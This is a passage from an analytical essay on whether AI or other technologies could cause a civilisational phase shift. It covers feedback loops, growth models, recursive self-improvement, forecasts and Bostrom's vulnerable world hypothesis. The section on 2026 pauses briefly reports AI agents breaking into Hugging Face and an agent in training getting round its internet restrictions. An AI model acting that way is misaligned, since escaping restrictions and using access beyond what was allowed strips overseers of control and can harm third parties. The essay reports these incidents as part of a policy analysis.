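Settled life then allowed larger families, and children could do useful work in the fields. More people meant more inventors and better farming, which fed still more people. This growth caused hysteresis, because once there were more people than the surrounding land could support by foraging, they could no longer return to foraging without many starving.

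Lenton and Scheffer trace similar feedback loops elsewhere. Farming states raised armies to fight horse-riding nomads, the nomads organised to plunder the richer states, and each side's advances forced the other to improve. In industrial Britain, profits paid for machines that lowered prices, which increased sales and profits. Cheap coal powered the machines. The railways and canals that carried the coal also opened new markets.

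A different variable jumps in each case. For farming it could be the share of food that people grow, and for industry the growth rate of output per person. If the farming account is right, people should have returned to foraging fairly often while their numbers were low enough, and almost never afterwards. Archaeologists could refute it by finding many dense farming populations that went back to foraging without first losing most of their people.

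The other accounts are harder to refute. Lenton and Scheffer set out to organise existing hypotheses without testing them, and they leave aside what triggered each revolution. One can draw a feedback loop for nearly any change after it has happened, but the loop may be too weak to cause a jump. For the link between population and invention in pre-industrial societies, Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimated gain of about 0.25. If "gain" has its usual meaning in feedback theory, an initial push grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, and then stops growing. That loop would have needed reinforcement from the other loops to produce runaway growth.

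Their account also gives reason to doubt that whatever spreads fastest will last. Conflict with nomads helped some states grow into enormous empires, but those empires usually didn't last as long as their size might suggest, because their elites fought over dwindling resources. This suggests that a feedback that breaks up one order may do nothing to stabilise the next.

### The planetary phase shift

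In *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework*, the writer and systems theorist Nafeez Ahmed argues that a phase shift of the whole civilisation has already begun. He builds on the adaptive cycle, which the ecologist C. S. Holling developed to describe how ecosystems change. In a forest, the cycle starts with growth, when new trees spread quickly over open ground. During the next stage, conservation, the forest matures and becomes slower-growing, denser and more efficient, but less able to cope with anything unusual. Release follows when a fire or an insect outbreak destroys much of the forest and frees the nutrients it had stored. In the last stage, reorganisation, different species compete for the cleared ground, and one combination begins a new cycle.

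Ahmed applies them to industrial civilisation. In passages of his 2024 paper that appear in the P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization*, he dates the start of growth to around the fifteenth century, conservation to 1945 and release to around 2000. He sees the financial, food, energy and environmental crises since then as symptoms of a single breakdown. In his summary in the Club of Rome's *Civilisation could leap into a new era of superabundance* (2025), he writes that new technologies are replacing old ones in energy, transport, food, materials and information. The result could be a cleaner and much richer civilisation or a new dark age, depending on whether institutions change too.

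Ahmed names no single variable whose sudden change would mark a phase shift. He suggests combining measures such as inequality, trust, temperature and the energy needed to extract fuel into a "phase shift index", but he gives no value at which the index would signal a shift. The stages are also loosely defined. His framework essay places civilisation in late conservation in one passage and in release in another, while the 2024 paper finds compelling evidence that it is entering reorganisation. An earlier draft, which he published as *‘Global Phase Shift’ as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*, warns against using the stages as rigid categories. That is sensible advice about history, but it makes the theory very hard to contradict.

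In the 2024 paper, Ahmed claims one measurable sign, which is that recessions have become longer and larger over the past century. Ahmed writes that this is consistent with critical slowing down. But American recessions have become shorter, from an average of about 18 months between the world wars to less than a year since 1945. Even if recessions had become longer and larger, that would not be enough to show critical slowing down, because economies also take longer to recover from bigger shocks. We would need evidence that economies now recover more slowly from shocks of the same size.

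Some of Ahmed's forecasts have dates. By 2030 the oil industry would use about a quarter of the energy it produces, and by 2050 half. Shared self-driving vehicles could cut private car ownership by about 90% as early as the 2030s. But these forecasts come from separate studies of oil and transport. They could all prove right even if there is no adaptive cycle, and if they fail, Ahmed can point to the barriers he says might delay them. His boldest prediction, first made in 2010, is that industrial civilisation as we know it will end before 2100 and a post-carbon society will replace it. If the world still runs mainly on fossil fuels in 2100, that prediction will have failed. A switch to solar power would only partly confirm it, since rival states could run on solar power too.

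Elsewhere the theory mostly redescribes events. Age of Transformation's *The End of Modernity?* presents today's disorder among the great powers as expected during release. If American dominance had lasted, one could just as easily have called it the rigidity of late conservation. Ahmed also leaves open whether the change will take decades or a century or more, so it might be a long transition.

The most testable part of Ahmed's work is a feedback loop between environmental damage and political breakdown. Drought and fuel shortages weaken a state, its government responds with force or by extracting more fuel, and the resulting damage weakens the state further. His main example is Syria, where a severe drought from 2006 to 2010 and falling oil revenue preceded the civil war. He claims only that climate change played at least an indirect part in the war. But the loop also requires political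 breakdown to cause more environmental damage. The war did ruin land and water systems, but Syria's carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly half, so the state's collapse weakened the part of the loop that runs through climate change.

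## Whether AI could cause a phase shift

Ahmed does not specify which variable would jump in his phase shift. People who expect AI to cause one say it would be the speed of technological progress. The feedback would come from AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Nobody has seen this happen without people involved in the research, so the case for it rests partly on much older evidence that growth can speed up.

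### Past accelerations

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, split two million years of world output into three growth modes, in each of which output doubles at a steady pace:

| Mode | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Another jump of that size would produce an economy that doubled every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thinks the pattern "weakly suggests" that such an economy might appear within a century.

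A new growth mode could take over abruptly. In one version of Hanson's fit, total output is the sum of several parts that have all been growing since the start, and the fastest-growing part is too small to notice for most of history. Once that part reaches 1% of output, it needs fewer than seven doublings to exceed the rest combined. If it doubled every two weeks, this would take about three months, so an economist watching total output would have almost no warning.

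But two jumps are weak evidence for predicting a third. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had put the next mode's doubling time between one month and four years, so Hanson's forecast changed a lot in two years. The world economy has also never doubled in 6.3 years, the pace his curve predicts once industry has fully taken over from farming, which on the curve happens only around 2020.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did without separate modes. Leaving aside random shocks, his model has the growth rate rise smoothly with the size of the economy:

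growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*.

Here *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. From figures going back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates that *B* is 0.55. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.55), or 68%, as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

That tiny probability assumes the model is right, and the past fifty years suggest that it isn't. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, which took 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Roodman estimates that the doubling that began in 1975 should have taken about ten years, but it took twenty. He acknowledges this problem and accepts that infinite output is physically impossible. But he argues that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady, so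 the past two centuries of steady growth in rich countries may be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could collapse as well as grow explosively.

The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that even modern growth compounds. In *Additive Growth* (2023), he found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts, as in 100 to 102 to 104, rather than by equal percentages. The amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If he is right, productivity growth has stepped up occasionally but has not tended to accelerate between those steps.

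The early figures are too poor to decide between these accounts. Hanson (1998) used a series by the economist Brad De Long and revised its prehistoric part. De Long had joined standard estimates of world output to much older estimates of population, so for nearly all of the two million years, "output" is largely a guess about how many people were alive. A smooth curve and a series of steps can both fit such numbers, but on Roodman's curve the growth rate should already be climbing, whereas a new mode of Hanson's could arrive after decades of unremarkable growth.

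Bad data can't account for the acceleration, though. An error of a factor of three in the population of 10,000 BCE would add or remove fewer than two doublings over the next ten thousand years, while the world economy doubled in just the nineteen years before 2019. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so a third time is believable, but we can't infer from this when it would happen or what would cause it. The old cause, more people having more ideas, is weakening as fertility falls, and AI is the main candidate to replace it.

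### When improvement speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving AI software, on a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of software means that the same chips can do twice as much research. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research (all research done so far) doubles.

Each new doubling of software needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, because researchers make the easier improvements first. But the software is now twice as good, so the same chips get through research twice as fast. The new doubling therefore takes

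2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, it needs 1.78 times as much research at twice the speed, and takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings after two years | Doublings after four years |
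|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

After two years, an observer could easily mistake one case for another. After four years, the software is about 250,000 times better than at the start in the top row and about 20 times better in the bottom row.

With *r* at 1.2, all the doublings take 55 months in total, so the formula gives infinitely good software in less than five years. Software must reach some limit before then. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can double its efficiency only once. As software gets closer to such limits, *r* falls below 1 and progress slows. If *r* is 0.7 from the start, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about seven years. In this model, machines able to design better machines cause an intelligence explosion only if *r* is above 1, whereas I. J.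 Good thought they would "unquestionably" cause one.

### Estimates of r

Researchers have to estimate *r* from a period in which people did most of the work. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have roughly tripled each year. That gives

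*r* ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

which is exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down.

The inputs are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, those estimates put *r* between 0.4 and 2.1. They measure somewhat different things, but the range includes both a rapid explosion and a fizzle. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it was. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown faster than efficiency, *r* is lower than the older data suggest.

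Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and Parker Whitfill of the AI evaluation group METR reach a similar conclusion in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They find suggestive evidence that *r* is above 1, but they think the data are weak and the models misspecified. A company could get better evidence by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and comparing what they achieve. This would be expensive, and so far the debate relies on models. One reader of Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's forecast *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence. The same caution applies to the table above, which shows what each value of *r* would imply but is not evidence for any of them.

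### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so each improvement in AI adds less than the model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this intermediate stage. AI progress speeds up without any more people or chips only if

*r* × (gain in research effort per gain in AI capability) × (gain in capability per gain in software efficiency) > 1.

All the gains are proportional. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many tests. Judging from past models, the last factor is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For *r* to equal 1, one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

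Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about a 9% gain in productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

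At 9% a point, a doubling of software efficiency raises research productivity by about 48%. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it would take 1.35 times as long as the last if nothing else changed. But staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Today's rapid progress therefore doesn't show that AI is driving its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of AI. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

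The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity much more than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9% a point, but the recent gain would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

Self-reports are also a poor measure of productivity. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers who used AI took longer over their tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. In a survey by METR, technical workers put their gains at between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be at most about 4% a point. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is reasonable evidence that the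 loop was not yet sustaining itself on average, but we can infer little from it about the next two or three years.

### A century in a decade

Faster AI research would matter to a world order mainly if it sped up progress in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that it would, and that a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

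The argument compares two growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast, because developers use more chips, more efficient algorithms and better ways of running finished models. As long as AI contributes almost nothing to research, its growth hardly affects the total. But suppose AI research effort is 1% of the human total and grows 25-fold a year. After one year it is 25% of the original human total, and after two years it is over six times as large as that total. Total research effort, which had grown by a few percent a year for decades, has then risen sevenfold in two years.

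MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 compressed into a decade. People would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. People would not have thought any faster, so it would have been as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The speed matters because governments and courts take years to adjust, and a phase shift happens when they can't keep up.

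### Bottlenecks

The steps of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can go. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and left the rest at its present speed, research would go ten times as fast. If it made only 70% instantaneous, research would go about 3.3 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Early on, its improvements cut the total cost considerably. Once the improved process costs almost nothing, further gains make no difference, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other. They expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check whether a change has worked, such as making a program run faster. It may help less with designing a new kind of model, because testing the design requires building the model.

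AI research needs chips for experiments as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training. A million AI researchers without the chips to test their ideas might add little. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large models, so a company may need more chips to benefit from them. Outside computing, experiments can take even longer. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress in drug development and particle physics than in mathematics.

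The cost of chips and energy also sets a limit. An industry that spends 1% of world output and triples its spending every year would need all of world output in just over four years. If AI progress depends on such spending, it must slow down unless AI makes the economy grow quickly enough to pay for more.

Some of these points have good replies. Researchers short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully, and AI could help them do so. The finding that algorithms improve fastest for large models may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. While companies kept buying more chips, researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with few.

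AI could also work on the bottlenecks themselves. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) describes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. Chip production involves mines, factories and power stations, so the chip loops would be slower than the software one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that they may take five to twenty years, compared with a few months for software. Even twenty years is short for a change of this size. The factories David describes did not run mostly on electric motors until about forty years after the first power stations.

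Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to the idea of an economy that doubles every week, but a weaker one to the idea of a century of progress in a decade or two. If a tenth of research work never got any faster, research could still speed up by at most tenfold, which is the speed-up MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If 30% never got any faster, a century of progress would still take only about thirty years, which is a quick transition for a constitution.

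### Whether fast research would change the world order

An acceleration in AI could be limited to computing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that produce most economic value. Machines can check answers in mathematics and programming, so AI could improve quickly in those fields while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or settling a border dispute. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems and leave the status quo mostly intact, although software that finds security flaws could do a lot of damage without being good at much else.

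The change would also have to be hard to reverse, as farming was once there were too many people to live by foraging. If AI labour made the world economy ten times larger, and people came to depend on AI for food, medicine and defence, switching it off would be similarly ruinous. A government might also fear that its rivals would keep their AI running. The world has not reached that point, and a modern economy could still do without AI, though with some losses. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

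### AI doing AI research in 2026

The share of AI research that AI does has grown very fast. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. If their ratings overstate Claude's role, the 26% figure is too high, but the rise since February is harder to explain this way unless the overstatement also grew.

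Cunningham and colleagues collect other signs from the companies. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to try next. The 2025 models did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is informative because many people expected that part of research to stay human for longer.

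An independent test gave a more mixed result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that AI can carry out the steps of a project and still fail to produce research that experts accept. If so, counting steps or lines of code would overstate AI's contribution.

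So far, the extra automation has not shown up as faster progress in capability. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI had greatly sped up its own development during 2026, the score should have started rising faster. It may not have done so because new methods take months to reach a finished model, because automation is making up for ideas getting harder to find, or because "leading" a piece of work adds less than it sounds. The index would also miss a change that began only a few weeks ago.

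### The forecasters

Forecasters disagree by decades. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical estimate in July 2026 for the first general AI system was October 2032.

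Part of the gap comes from the questions. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could build a better version of itself long before it met that standard in a field such as law. A question about acceleration is more relevant. In 2025, METR asked experts and strong forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters.

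It is hard to know whom to trust. Clark sees unpublished results, but he works for a company that is raising money on the promise of rapid progress. The forecasters have good records on ordinary political and economic questions, but their skill may not carry over to a process with no precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Even the 8% is a serious chance of a very large change within three years. Nobody in this debate has grounds for ruling out a phase shift, but the forecasts differ too much to justify treating such a shift as likely on any particular date.

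### The pauses of 2026

If AI started to cause a phase shift, people might choose to slow it down. Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after their own systems behaved dangerously. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

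In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions show that a leading company can stop, at considerable expense, when it has just seen something go wrong. The equation for *r* leaves out this kind of negative feedback. But the decisions don't show that the industry can slow down together. While OpenAI was holding back, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI may have lost some of its lead without much delaying the best AI in the world.

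A short pause also changes less than it seems to. In the model, a two-week pause delays every later doubling by two weeks but doesn't change *r*. The world's supply of chips keeps growing during a pause. At the recent rate, it could be about 1.8 times as large after six months, so a developer that had stopped for that long might make up some of the lost time. A lasting limit on how many chips go into AI research would have more effect, because it would restrict the effort that each new generation of AI can put into developing the next.

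In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. A company can let in evaluators on its own, but if it slows down on its own, it falls behind, which is the same problem that keeps a state from disarming alone. Anthropic had already run into this problem in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

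Governments could get around that problem by binding everyone at once. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Governments could change their minds after a worse accident, and they would have something visible to regulate because AI needs very large data centres.

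Local opposition has already stopped some of those data centres, often for reasons that have little to do with self-accelerating research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations worth $85 billion over three years. Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest more than eight times that amount, $725 billion, in 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware.

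## Other technologies that could cause a phase shift

Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy within a few years, yet eighty years later the world still has competing states and industrial economies. A technology can transform its own field without causing a phase shift. Four tests, drawn from the definition of a phase shift, help to tell the difference:

- **Reach:** does it change most sectors of life, including who holds power and how production works?
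- **Feedback:** does each step make the next one larger or more likely?
- **Speed:** does it outrun the governments, courts and markets that would have to adjust?
- **Irreversibility:** would the old order stay gone if the original cause disappeared?

The atomic bomb passes every test for a phase shift except reach. Each superpower's arsenal gave the other a reason to build more, the first bomb fell on a city less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and nobody can uninvent it. But it left most farms, factories and laws as they were.

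The speed test depends on both how fast the technology develops and how slowly institutions adapt. Digital technology already develops faster than the laws and norms that govern it, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a "pacing problem".

### If nuclear bombs had been easy

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered in 1933 that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

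Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed researchers would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After losing a few cities, governments might have watched everyone, confiscated all glass and batteries, and executed people for possessing them.

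That is Bostrom's optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. The danger returns when their descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

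The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch their territory closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

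This roughly describes the status quo. If the hypothesis is true and invention continues, the present order will therefore probably end in either a disaster or a new order with much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom sees little hope in the alternatives, because stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe and changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone.

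He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use devastating weapons | A nuclear first strike that destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate |
| 2b | Many people each gain from an act that does slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
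| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Scientists have badly misjudged hidden risks before. In 1954 American physicists calculated that a bomb test would release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, or 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not take part in the reaction.

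Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would pass all four tests. Every sector would have to change to control dangerous materials. Each attack would make more people aware of the method, and knowledge of it would survive even the collapse of civilisation.

### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In today's population that would be over 8,300 people. If each of them tried to destroy one city and the police stopped 99% of them, 83 cities would still be destroyed. The police would have to stop about 99.99% of them to keep the average below one city.

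Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to check. At his illustrative price of $140 per person a year, the system would cost about $1.2 trillion a year for today's population, or roughly 1% of world output.

False alarms would be a larger problem than money. If the software wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse 8.3 million people, about a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter. The error rate would have to be ten times lower to reach even that ratio.

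The system would take years to build, but a new danger might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories.

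Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also stops short of fully endorsing the remedy, and warns that it could produce a bad singleton that nobody could remove, or let an intolerant majority use surveillance to impose its views on everyone else.

### Objections to the hypothesis and the remedy

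In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that individuals or small groups are becoming more destructive. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg put nuclear weapons level with the AK-47 on one index of lethality per dollar. AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), a think-tank article, argues instead that technology is increasing what individuals can destroy faster than states can improve their defences.

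A rising trend in the damage one person could do would be good evidence for the hypothesis. A flat trend is only weak evidence against it, because in the story of easy nukes the trend would have been flat until Szilard's idea got out. Hanson's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy, because one can imagine equally extreme cases in which stronger government causes the disaster.

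Better defences might also make surveillance unnecessary. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, good vaccines and protective equipment could deal with even a very dangerous pandemic if they were cheap enough. One reader replied that a defence, once discovered, would still have to be deployed everywhere, while an attacker might need to succeed only once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also doubts that defences will be good enough against every kind of weapon. Bostrom's definition of a black ball excludes any technology that people can defend against in time, so the dispute is about how many black balls there are.

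A government able to watch everyone in order to prevent a disaster might instead use that power mainly to stay in office. Just over a quarter of humanity lives in democracies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, down from almost half in 2016. Much of that fall comes from India no longer being classed as a democracy, but on either figure most people would be watched by governments they cannot vote out. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes a researcher named Feldstein, who found that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect rights in their surveillance programmes.

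Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that a security elite could pursue the interests of dominant states while claiming to protect humanity. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy for catastrophic risk will do more harm than good.

Surveillance might also create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens. The objection's strength also depends on how well the surveillance works. If surveillance doubled the number of plotters, attacks would still fall by 98% if it stopped 99% of them, but would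 rise by 20% if it stopped only 40%.

Ćirković would rather start by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers could anticipate the dangerous ones. He objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random, when most of it builds on closely related technologies in small steps. A good map would be useful to governments, but it would also help attackers find dangerous technologies.

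### Sunlight and batteries

Cheap solar power is already spreading. The price of panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. These totals imply that the price fell by an average of about 27% each time capacity doubled. Lower prices then attracted more buyers, which increased capacity further.

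In 2024 the world installed about 600 gigawatts of solar panels, bringing the total above two terawatts. New large solar farms produced electricity for an average of about 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Batteries have become much cheaper too, and by late 2025 a large grid battery cost about $125 per kilowatt-hour of capacity outside China and the United States. At that price, a solar farm that stored half its output for use after dark could supply electricity for about 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

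Solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024 and nearly 9% in the first half of 2025. But electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use, so a mostly solar economy is probably decades away. Existing power stations, vehicles and furnaces will slow the change.

A solar economy would reduce the income of oil exporters and the importance of tanker routes. It would also make other countries somewhat dependent on China, which makes more than four fifths of the world's panels. That dependence would be weaker than dependence on imported oil, because a country under embargo soon runs short of fuel but can keep using its existing panels for decades.

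Solar power passes the feedback test, and it is hard to undo because a finished solar farm costs very little to run. But it fails the speed test, and it only partly passes the reach test because governments could switch to solar and still rule the same territories.

### Greatly extended lives

World life expectancy is about 73 years. The longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. Several drugs extend the lives of mice, but nobody has shown that a drug can slow human ageing enough to lengthen lives. This evidence gives no good basis for predicting when people might routinely live for centuries.

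If they did, retirement at 65 would make no sense, inheritance would become rare, and many professions would have few openings for the young. If couples also had 1.5 children on average and nobody died, each generation would be three quarters as large as the one before. About 130 million babies are born each year, or 3.6 billion in a 28-year generation, so all later generations together would add about 11 billion people. World population would level off at around 19 billion instead of shrinking.

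These changes would reach most of society, but slowly. Even if everyone stopped ageing tomorrow, nobody would get more than one year older each year, so governments would have decades to reform pensions and careers. Even without breaking up the present order, longer lives could greatly affect how long rulers stay in power.

### Copied minds

Whole-brain emulation would be a much faster shock. Once employers could copy trained workers, the workforce could grow as fast as the supply of computers. At the recent growth rate of AI chips, the workforce would double every seven months, whereas a human population growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. Some of the copies could design better chips, which would allow still more copies.

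Few present institutions could cope if people could be copied digitally. Wages would fall if anyone could copy a skilled worker for the price of some computing time. A candidate who made a million copies of a supporter could win almost any election in which copies could vote.

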